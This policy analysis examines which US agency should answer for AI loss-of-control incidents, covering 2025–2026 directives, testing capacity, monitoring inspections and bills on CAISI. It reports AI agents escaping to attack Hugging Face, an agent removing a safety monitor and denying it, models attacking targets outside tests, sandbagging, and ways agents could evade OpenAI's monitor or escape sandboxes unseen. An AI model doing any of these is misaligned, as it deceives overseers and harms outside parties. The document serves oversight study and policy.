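The plan treats part of the problem as a research question. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends a research program on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), control and robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead the program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. One stated reason is that the military cannot easily use unpredictable systems.

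The plan recommends that NIST, including CAISI, work with industry to add AI to the standards and tools that incident response teams use, and that CISA revise its response playbooks to cover AI systems. These are sensible steps that could have helped responders to the Hugging Face break-in. But they are recommendations without deadlines, so the plan gives several agencies related work without making any of them answerable for loss of control.

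The administration's next steps had even less to do with loss-of-control risk. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, he proposed a framework for federal legislation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* summarizes the framework's topics as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce.

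### The June order on frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Center for American Progress traces the June 2 order, Executive Order 14409, to that announcement. The order changed which agencies lead on frontier models. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA design the voluntary testing scheme, and they consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among other offices.

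*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs these agencies to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

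This gives nobody a duty over loss of control. The benchmark is still relevant, because an agent needs hacking skills to break out of a secure test environment. But it measures what a model can do when asked, so the NSA could rate a model's skills accurately and still not know whether it would attack a company without being told to.

The think tank IAPS collected reactions to the order. In hers, Brianna Rosen called the focus on hacking understandable but wanted officials to consider other dangerous capabilities too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack. An escaped agent is an internal threat, so it falls under AI safety, which appears to have lost attention.

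The Congressional Research Service also notes that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### Control of the government's own AI

Three days later, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which refers to control far more than the June 2 order does. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the opposite of loss of control.

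The duty covers only the government's own national security systems. An intelligence agency's director would be accountable if the agency lost control of an AI agent, but the memorandum would not apply if a company lost control of the same model in its own laboratory.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to prioritize research on controllability. It gave the intelligence director and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, until early October to submit standard testing methods. It calls for partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships can include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff.

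The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, including when caused by malfunctions. The published text never uses the term outside the definitions, though a classified annex may assign the work. The definition also fits an escape poorly, because the performance of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not degraded.

Another provision could make an emergency harder to handle. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off their software during a mission. But a developer is often the first to discover that its model misbehaves, and under this policy the developer would need the government's approval before disabling the military's copy.

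*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis by the think tank CFR, contrasts Biden's voluntary testing through a civilian body with Trump's use of in-house testing and contract terms. It praises the new standard's precision but warns that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it. Contract terms bind companies more firmly than a voluntary scheme does, but only for what they sell to the government.

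About a month before OpenAI's agents reached the public internet, NSPM-11 also rescinded NSM-25, the only directive that had assigned a civilian agency to test private models for autonomous malicious behavior. NSM-25 would probably not have prevented the attack, since its testing was voluntary and aimed at models before public release. CAISI can still test for autonomy if companies agree, but it no longer has a presidential instruction to do so.

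### The unpublished August framework

The June 2 order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary testing scheme. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and that several senators wrote to ask for details.

The framework is secret, so it is impossible to check whether it gives any official a duty over loss of control. Axios reported at the time that it had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. It might contain a private arrangement for telling the government about such incidents, which would be valuable in an emergency, but Congress cannot easily hold an official to a duty it has not seen.

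There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A published cyber benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons apply much less to the names of the responsible officials, the deadlines for notifying them and a company's right to appeal.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order Trump signed on September 29 mostly changes terminology and creates no safety duty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that federal agencies must call the technology "super intelligence" in letters, reports and websites, with exceptions for existing rules, contracts and grants. The legal definition remains the same, but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, which could eventually affect what an AI law covers.

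The six-company accord of the same day was a separate document, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

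Good internal controls and outside audits could reduce loss-of-control risk more than anything else in Trump's directives, because they can cover models that a company uses only internally. But the accord leaves enforcement to the companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary commitments. No agency has to check that a company keeps them, and a company that breaks them has not violated an executive order.

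The signers and the White House also disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the accord relies on the same kind of internal judgment that had just failed at OpenAI.

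Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, days after meeting the companies' leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Clayton, the intelligence director, leads the force, and its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Carter reported.

A group this senior could settle disputes between agencies quickly. If an AI system escaped, Clayton could bring together intelligence about copies of it abroad. Bessent's department already helps run the testing scheme. But announcing a task force doesn't give it power over companies. The intelligence director oversees agencies that focus mainly on foreign intelligence, and has no statutory authority to inspect an American AI laboratory or stop its tests. No published directive makes the task force responsible for loss of control.

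### The directives compared

The table covers the five directives that assign technical work. The August framework implements the June 2 order, so it has no separate column. The September order, the accord and the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force assign none of these duties to an agency.

| Duty | Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | NSM-25 (2024, rescinded) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Order 14409 (June 2, 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 5, 2026) |
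|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing private models | Developers report their own results | AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests | CAISI leads, with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA design voluntary scheme | None, except for models the government adopts |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Evading control is in the definition; developers report self-replication tests | AI Safety Institute tests for autonomous malicious behavior | Not a named testing risk | None | Agencies must keep their own national security AI controllable |
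| Cyber | Developers report hacking tests | NSA runs classified tests; AI Safety Institute runs others | CAISI leads evaluations | NSA designates models; CISA protects civilian networks | Defense, Energy, intelligence agencies and NSA help willing companies with security |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Energy Department builds evaluation tools | Energy tests nuclear risks; several agencies cover chemical and biological risks | CAISI works with expert agencies | None | None for private models |
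| Incident response | Homeland Security gets an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | No agency leads; the institute passes warnings to developers | NIST leads on standards; CISA revises playbooks | None for escaped AI | Defined, but not assigned in the public text |
| Research | Energy Department builds testbeds | Eight agencies prioritize safety research | Pentagon research agency leads on control | Budget office looks for grants to detect vulnerabilities | National security agencies prioritize controllability |

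Most of these directives gave testing a lead agency, although the lead has moved toward the NSA and Treasury. There has never been a lead agency for responding to the escape of a private model. Research on control survived the change of president better than testing for autonomy did, perhaps because the military wants controllable systems for its own reasons.

### The export controls on Anthropic

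The Commerce Department's June 12 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also cut off American users, though export law concerns foreign countries and foreign people. This may be because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, and a company may be unable to check every user's nationality.

The concern was about hacking rather than a model escaping human control. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the controls 18 days later.

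According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were already in court. There is no public proof that this dispute caused the export controls, but outsiders could not rule it out because the government did not have to publish its reasons.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it broadly as planned, because the government had asked it to. It also told officials who those partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available. The government did not need an export order. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason to agree.

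On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The same day, OpenAI's test agents, some running a version of that model, reached the public internet on their way to Hugging Face. Officials had been deciding who outside OpenAI could use the model, but the more urgent danger came from OpenAI's own use of it.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration is licensing frontier models without a statute, because it now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The center contrasts these powers with Biden's order, which imposed only two main kinds of rules on AI and cloud companies. Trump had attacked that order as a burden on innovation.

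The think tank worries most about favoritism. A president could let one political party's committee use a powerful new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor that the president's family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but they are a serious objection to the system because secret rules would make it hard to find out whether either had happened.

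The administration would dispute the word "licensing", because the June 2 order expressly rules out a mandatory license and a company can legally decline to join the testing scheme. In a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) found no penalty for declining, but warned that companies that stay out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to cybersecurity resources. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

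The administration argues more broadly that cooperation works better than regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies overreaching and harmful. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vance spoke at the September signing of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

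Speed is a good argument for this approach. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models and then released them in less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance. By comparison, CISA still had not finished a rule on cyber-incident reporting in November 2026, though Congress had ordered it in 2022. A statute that set detailed technical tests could be out of date before its first deadline.

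But a statute could also allow flexibility if Congress authorized temporary restrictions and left the technical standards to an agency. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. This would let the president act almost as quickly and make abuse easier to catch.

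### What a president could do alone

The White House doesn't need a new law to manage loss-of-control risk much better than it does now. Trump could restore the 2024 instruction to test for autonomous malicious behavior and, if developers agreed, extend it to models used only inside companies. He could name one official to receive reports of escaped agents and require other agencies to forward such reports to that official. Government contracts could require AI suppliers to report escapes promptly, including those involving models the government had not bought.

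He could also revive Biden's reporting rule and add escapes to what developers must report. That would close much of the gap that OpenAI's incident exposed. It would probably be the most useful step, but also the most open to legal challenge, because the Defense Production Act does not mention AI safety and the courts have become less willing to accept broad readings of old statutes.

A president could not create a reliable power to stop a dangerous test inside a company. Anthropic complied with formal export controls and OpenAI with an informal request. Both companies wanted to sell their models, and neither challenged the government. Similar pressure might fail against a company that had no plans to release a model, did little business with the government and believed that stopping would let a competitor win. Officials would then need a legal order that a court would enforce quickly.

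Funding also limits both June directives. They depend on existing appropriations, so agencies must take staff and money from other work unless Congress provides more.

The directives have also been short-lived. NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months, and its most important testing deadline fell after Biden left office. Loss-of-control work needs people who spend years building tests and learning how particular companies operate. It is hard to recruit them, or to persuade companies to plan around their work, when the next president can cancel the program unilaterally.

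## What technical capacity would a responsible agency need?

An agency responsible for AI loss of control would need to test models for autonomy and self-replication, inspect how developers monitor their own agents, judge developers' safety arguments, analyze incidents, and advise officials on whether to shut a system down. Two Washington think tanks have recommended budgets of $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, which could cover much of this work. That is modest by federal standards. Hiring the right people would be harder than funding the work, because AI companies pay them far more, and so would getting them access to the companies' systems.

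### Testing for autonomy and self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier models by late 2025, so its work is a good measure of what testing involves. One of its test sets, *RepliBench*, divides self-replication into four steps: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting the copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

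In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of those task groups. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models were good at getting computing power and money, but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. The tasks were also simpler than real self-replication, and AISI thought the models of the time were unlikely to replicate themselves outside a laboratory.

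Those figures predate today's models, which are much better at the hacking an escaped model could use to take over computers. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test suggests that the 2025 results are a poor guide to what a current model could do, though it did not measure self-replication.

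An agency would also have to test whether a model tends to misuse such skills. In September, AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity test and checked whether it attacked targets outside the test. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks could not reach real targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

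AISI had good reason to simulate everything. In the July incident at the institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An agency that tests dangerous agents therefore needs its own security staff to reduce the risk that its tests cause a loss-of-control incident.

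A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model sandbagging without being told to, though some could when instructed. One way to detect sandbagging is to examine a model's internal activity, but testers can do that only if the developer gives them much deeper access than paying customers have.

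### Inspecting a developer's monitoring

On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, two outside researchers began testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. In this system, an AI model reviews what the agents do and flags signs of misalignment for people to check. The researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for three weeks.

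*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that mainly aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitoring system covered and to find out whether agents could disable or evade it. The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions and settings. They interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page report for the company. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers had an escort and had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises.

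The researchers estimated that between 75% and 94% of agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal coding agents the figure was 99.2%, but one gap left about 10% of that eligible activity unmonitored from May to July. OpenAI's staff had already spotted this gap. The monitoring system also did not cover reinforcement learning training runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

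The pair found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. One method could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). This concern is realistic, since Constantin notes that a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The exercise covered the system only as it stood on July 21. An agency would have to check the repairs and keep testing as the developer changed its models and software.

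The exercise suggests that an agency could do this work with a small staff, because two people found serious flaws in three weeks. If an agency sent two people to each of five developers for three weeks every quarter, the visits would take 120 person-weeks a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. Preparing for the visits, writing reports and checking fixes might double or triple that.

Finding suitable people is a bigger problem. David Rein, the METR researcher at OpenAI, had also carried out the similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that METR (2026) described in March. A government program would need perhaps a dozen people who could do this work.

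### Judging safety arguments

Developers increasingly write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. A reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the evidence often concerns monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, calls the ability to monitor a model a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

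METR's exercise at Anthropic shows what such a review can involve. Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model had described many of the company's monitoring and security systems. Rein attacked some of those systems and found several new vulnerabilities, but METR concluded that none severely undermined the report's major claims.

Reaching that conclusion takes more judgment than finding the flaws. A reviewer must understand both how frontier models work and how a safety argument can fail, for instance because two safeguards that look independent depend on the same software. Few people have both skills, so an agency could pair AI researchers with engineers from nuclear power or aviation, where regulators have reviewed safety arguments for decades.

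Reviewers would need the developer's full safety case and the test results behind it, including anything removed from the public version. They should also be able to repeat important tests, because the developer chooses which results to include.

### Analyzing incidents

OpenAI had planned to give the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, for six days in all, because the first set of data was too limited. The investigators reached useful conclusions, but an agency with a legal right to the records would not have needed an invitation.

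No small team could read the records of about 1,200 agents, so investigators must use AI models to search them. Commercial models may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyze real attack code. An agency should therefore have a capable model that will not refuse this work, running on its own computers, before an incident begins.

The agency would also need more staff to respond quickly. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on August 26, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That is fast for a careful investigation but far too slow for an emergency. Keeping one expert on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, including cover for weekends and holidays.

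### Advising on a shutdown

An official who can order a shutdown needs to know what to switch off, whether that will work and what else will stop working. The agency's technical staff should know in advance where each developer runs its most capable models and who can turn them off. They should also be able to check that a company has obeyed the order, since OpenAI overlooked a version of its research model when it shut down that family of models in July.

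IFP recommends that CAISI write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and "if-then" commitments that tie specific findings to specific responses. Its proposal concerns AI systems that do AI research, but the approach also suits shutdowns. If officials agree on the thresholds beforehand, they can focus in an emergency on whether a model has crossed one.

IFP also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the leading AI companies. Embedded staff would already know a developer's systems well in an emergency. But they might come to see problems the way the company does, so the agency should rotate them and have someone else make the final recommendation.

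### The five tasks compared

The table gives rough requirements for each task, judged from the examples above.

| Task | People | Access | Computing power | Security clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | AI engineers to build and run tests; security staff to contain them | Models before internal use, with safeguards off; internal activity | High | Some, for classified tests |
| Inspecting monitoring | Pairs of researchers with experience of attacking AI monitors | Code, settings, documents and staff | Low, if they use the developer's computers | Usually none |
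| Judging safety arguments | Senior AI researchers and safety engineers | The full argument and the results behind it | Moderate, to repeat key tests | Few |
| Analyzing incidents | Investigators and security experts on call | Logs, agent transcripts and the models involved | High for short periods | Some, if a foreign government may be involved |
| Advising on a shutdown | A small senior group on call | Up-to-date knowledge of where models run | Low | Most of the group |

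Testing needs a lot of computing power because results vary between attempts. AISI normally repeated each task 10 times for each model, and some tasks take an agent hours. An agency could save money by testing on the developer's computers, but the developer might then see the tests and train its next model to pass them.

Classified tests need separate, secure computers, which federal agencies already lack, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute. An investigation for a top-secret clearance can take many months, so the agency would need to start the process before an emergency. But most of the work involves trade secrets rather than classified information, so requiring a clearance for every job would exclude many foreign-born researchers for little benefit.

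### Why the work is getting harder

An agency would have to keep updating its tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published on December 2, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which many monitors read to find out what a model is planning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

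Recent models are also better at leaving particular information out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI studied only instructed models, so the result does not show how often models hide their reasoning in normal use.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can do. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one in six runs overall. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most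 complex steps.

Monitoring is therefore still useful, but an agency should not assume a monitor that works on one model will work on the next. Pachocki and colleagues also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. METR reported a similar problem with testing in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research were getting harder to measure.

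Faster AI research could make this worse. AISI's *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI warns that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and assess the risks. An agency would need researchers to invent new tests as well as staff to run existing ones. If Congress funded only routine inspections, the agency's methods could be out of date within a year.

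### What it would cost

IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and increasing its staff to 184 people. It also reports that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50 million to $100 million a year. The two proposed budgets are similar even though the think tanks have different politics.

IFP's figures work out to about $457,000 per employee. Pay would probably account for less than half of this amount. The highest salary on the main federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, so even if all 184 employees earned that much, salaries would total about $36 million. The rest would have to cover benefits, computing power, secure offices and outside contractors.

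AISI is the closest foreign comparison. In 2023 the British government gave the task force that became AISI £100 million as start-up money rather than an annual budget. The comparison at least suggests that the American proposals are not extravagant.

An agency with full responsibility for loss-of-control risk would probably need more than $100 million a year. Neither proposal was for an agency with legal power over developers. Such an agency would need lawyers, inspectors and enough staff to respond to emergencies at any hour. IFP calls its figure a minimum and expects managing the risks of automated AI research to take substantially more. The total would also grow with the number of frontier developers and the number of models each one used internally.

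### Hiring people who could work at an AI company

Money from Congress would not fix the salary problem by itself. Mahmood notes that the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000 a year. Paying 184 people that much would cost $92 million, more than IFP's entire proposed budget. It would also be illegal, because bonuses can raise an employee's total pay only to $250,600, although the government's personnel office can approve more for a few critical positions.

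Normal federal hiring is also slow, with rigid rules for ranking and interviewing candidates. A direct-hire authority lets agencies avoid most of those rules for technical AI jobs through 2028. Mahmood argues that the authority makes selecting candidates easier, but that attracting them is the harder part.

Many AI researchers would also have to sell most of their shares in AI companies before taking a government job. Mahmood rightly treats this as a barrier to hiring, but there is a good reason for the rule. A safety reviewer who owned OpenAI shares could lose a lot of money by recommending that OpenAI stop training a model.

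Mahmood also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. Reservists could help an agency build software or buy AI systems, but they are a poor fit for oversight, since a reservist from Google would have to inspect either Google or one of its competitors.

A more promising idea is a new hiring authority that would let each agency pay up to 20 AI experts outside the normal salary scale, as the Pentagon already can for a limited number of specialists. Twenty people could lead the inspections and safety reviews, where experience is scarcest, and train other staff, though they could not run the whole program.

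Some good people will accept lower pay for public service. The government's Tech Force program, which plans to place 1,000 technologists in agencies, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But its fellows serve for only one or two years, and an overseer needs time to learn how each developer works.

### Could outside evaluators do it instead?

METR and Redwood Research have shown that people outside government can do some of this work well. They can hire quickly and set their own pay. But developers currently decide which outsiders to invite, what to show them and what they may publish. OpenAI redacted details of the most serious exploit in the monitoring exercise. It may have had good security reasons, but outsiders can't verify them.

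In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse to make outside evaluators more independent. It would accredit evaluators, collect fees from participating AI companies and assign an evaluator to each company. Companies would pay for their audits but could not choose a lenient auditor. The proposal compares this to financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts.

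The federation also expects federal agencies to become less independent after recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. It argues that private auditors might be harder to pressure than civil servants if a president wanted to protect a favored AI company. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president might pressure it to assign friendly auditors.

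The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Congress could solve that by making audits mandatory. It would be harder to give private auditors everything a government official can have, such as intelligence on foreign attacks or the power to demand a cloud company's records in an emergency. Accreditation also would not immediately create more experts, so METR and Redwood would probably have to do much of the early work, as they do now.

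A mixed system looks better than having the agency do all the work itself or outsource all of it. Accredited outside evaluators could do much of the routine testing and many of the monitoring inspections. The agency itself would investigate serious incidents and advise on shutdowns, because both may require legal powers and secret information. For testing, IFP similarly wants CAISI to expand its own staff and organize a group of outside evaluators.

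The agency would still need enough experts to check the evaluators' work. The Federal Aviation Administration learned this after letting Boeing's own employees handle much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the agency's control over that work. Independent auditors would have less reason than Boeing's employees to overlook a problem, but they could still miss one.

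## Should the Commerce Department and its AI standards center have the job?

Most bills in Congress that would create a frontier AI regulator would put it in the Commerce Department. The department houses CAISI and runs the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. But CAISI is small, has no permanent director and cannot compel a company to do anything. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary shut down a dangerous model, but it provides almost no staff or money to help the Secretary decide when to do so.

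### A center with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. Congress did not create it, so a Commerce Secretary can rename, shrink or close it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

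In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. CAISI continued the institute's technical work, and that year it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Together, they could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

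In 2026, the White House began to restrict what CAISI could say. On May 5, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Gold reported that CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later at the request of the White House, which thought it would conflict with the coming executive order. The White House then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public.

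The center has also had trouble keeping leaders. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who was CAISI's senior technical adviser, has left too.

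CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

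The informal reporting is a small legal change, because the president could already direct CAISI through the Commerce Secretary. Some people told the Associated Press that a closer tie to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But informal instructions are hard for outsiders to trace. If CAISI found that a model was likely to escape and a White House adviser asked it to soften the finding, the public probably wouldn't learn about the original finding or the request.

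The center is also tiny. In August, Gold reported that it had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, while its British counterpart had three times as many staff. In November, the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If CAISI sent two inspectors to each of five developers, a third of its staff would be away from their other work.

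### The Senate proposals of 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing extreme risks from AI. It would have required developers of the largest models to notify the government before training them and get a license before releasing them. The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It listed the Commerce Department as one of four possible overseers, along with the Energy Department, a new agency and a body that would coordinate existing agencies.

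That December, the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan chose Commerce for the job. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the department to review frontier models for similar threats. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Neither proposal was aimed at loss of control. An office based on them would have checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but might never have checked whether it would leave its test environment on its own.

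Two other bills that year, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have put the safety institute itself into law. Both cleared committee but expired with that Congress. They would have protected the institute from a Secretary who wanted to close it, but its work with companies would have remained voluntary. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI flaws to its national database of software vulnerabilities. Despite its title, it would not have required developers to report incidents.

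### The 2026 bills to make CAISI permanent

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to make CAISI permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because he could not yet say what the right numbers were.

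The Great American AI Act would go further by making CAISI a regulator. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on June 4 to get comments before introducing a bill. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

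The draft would make developers publish reports on their models' risks and hire outside auditors. CAISI would certify the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that developers would report accidents to CAISI and could face civil penalties of $1 million per violation. Some in the industry objected to the audits and to sharing so much data.

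### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill keeps much of the June draft but adds a shutdown power and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of to CAISI.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "critical safety incident" to include "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the bill, a developer must report such an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The rule also covers models that a company uses only internally.

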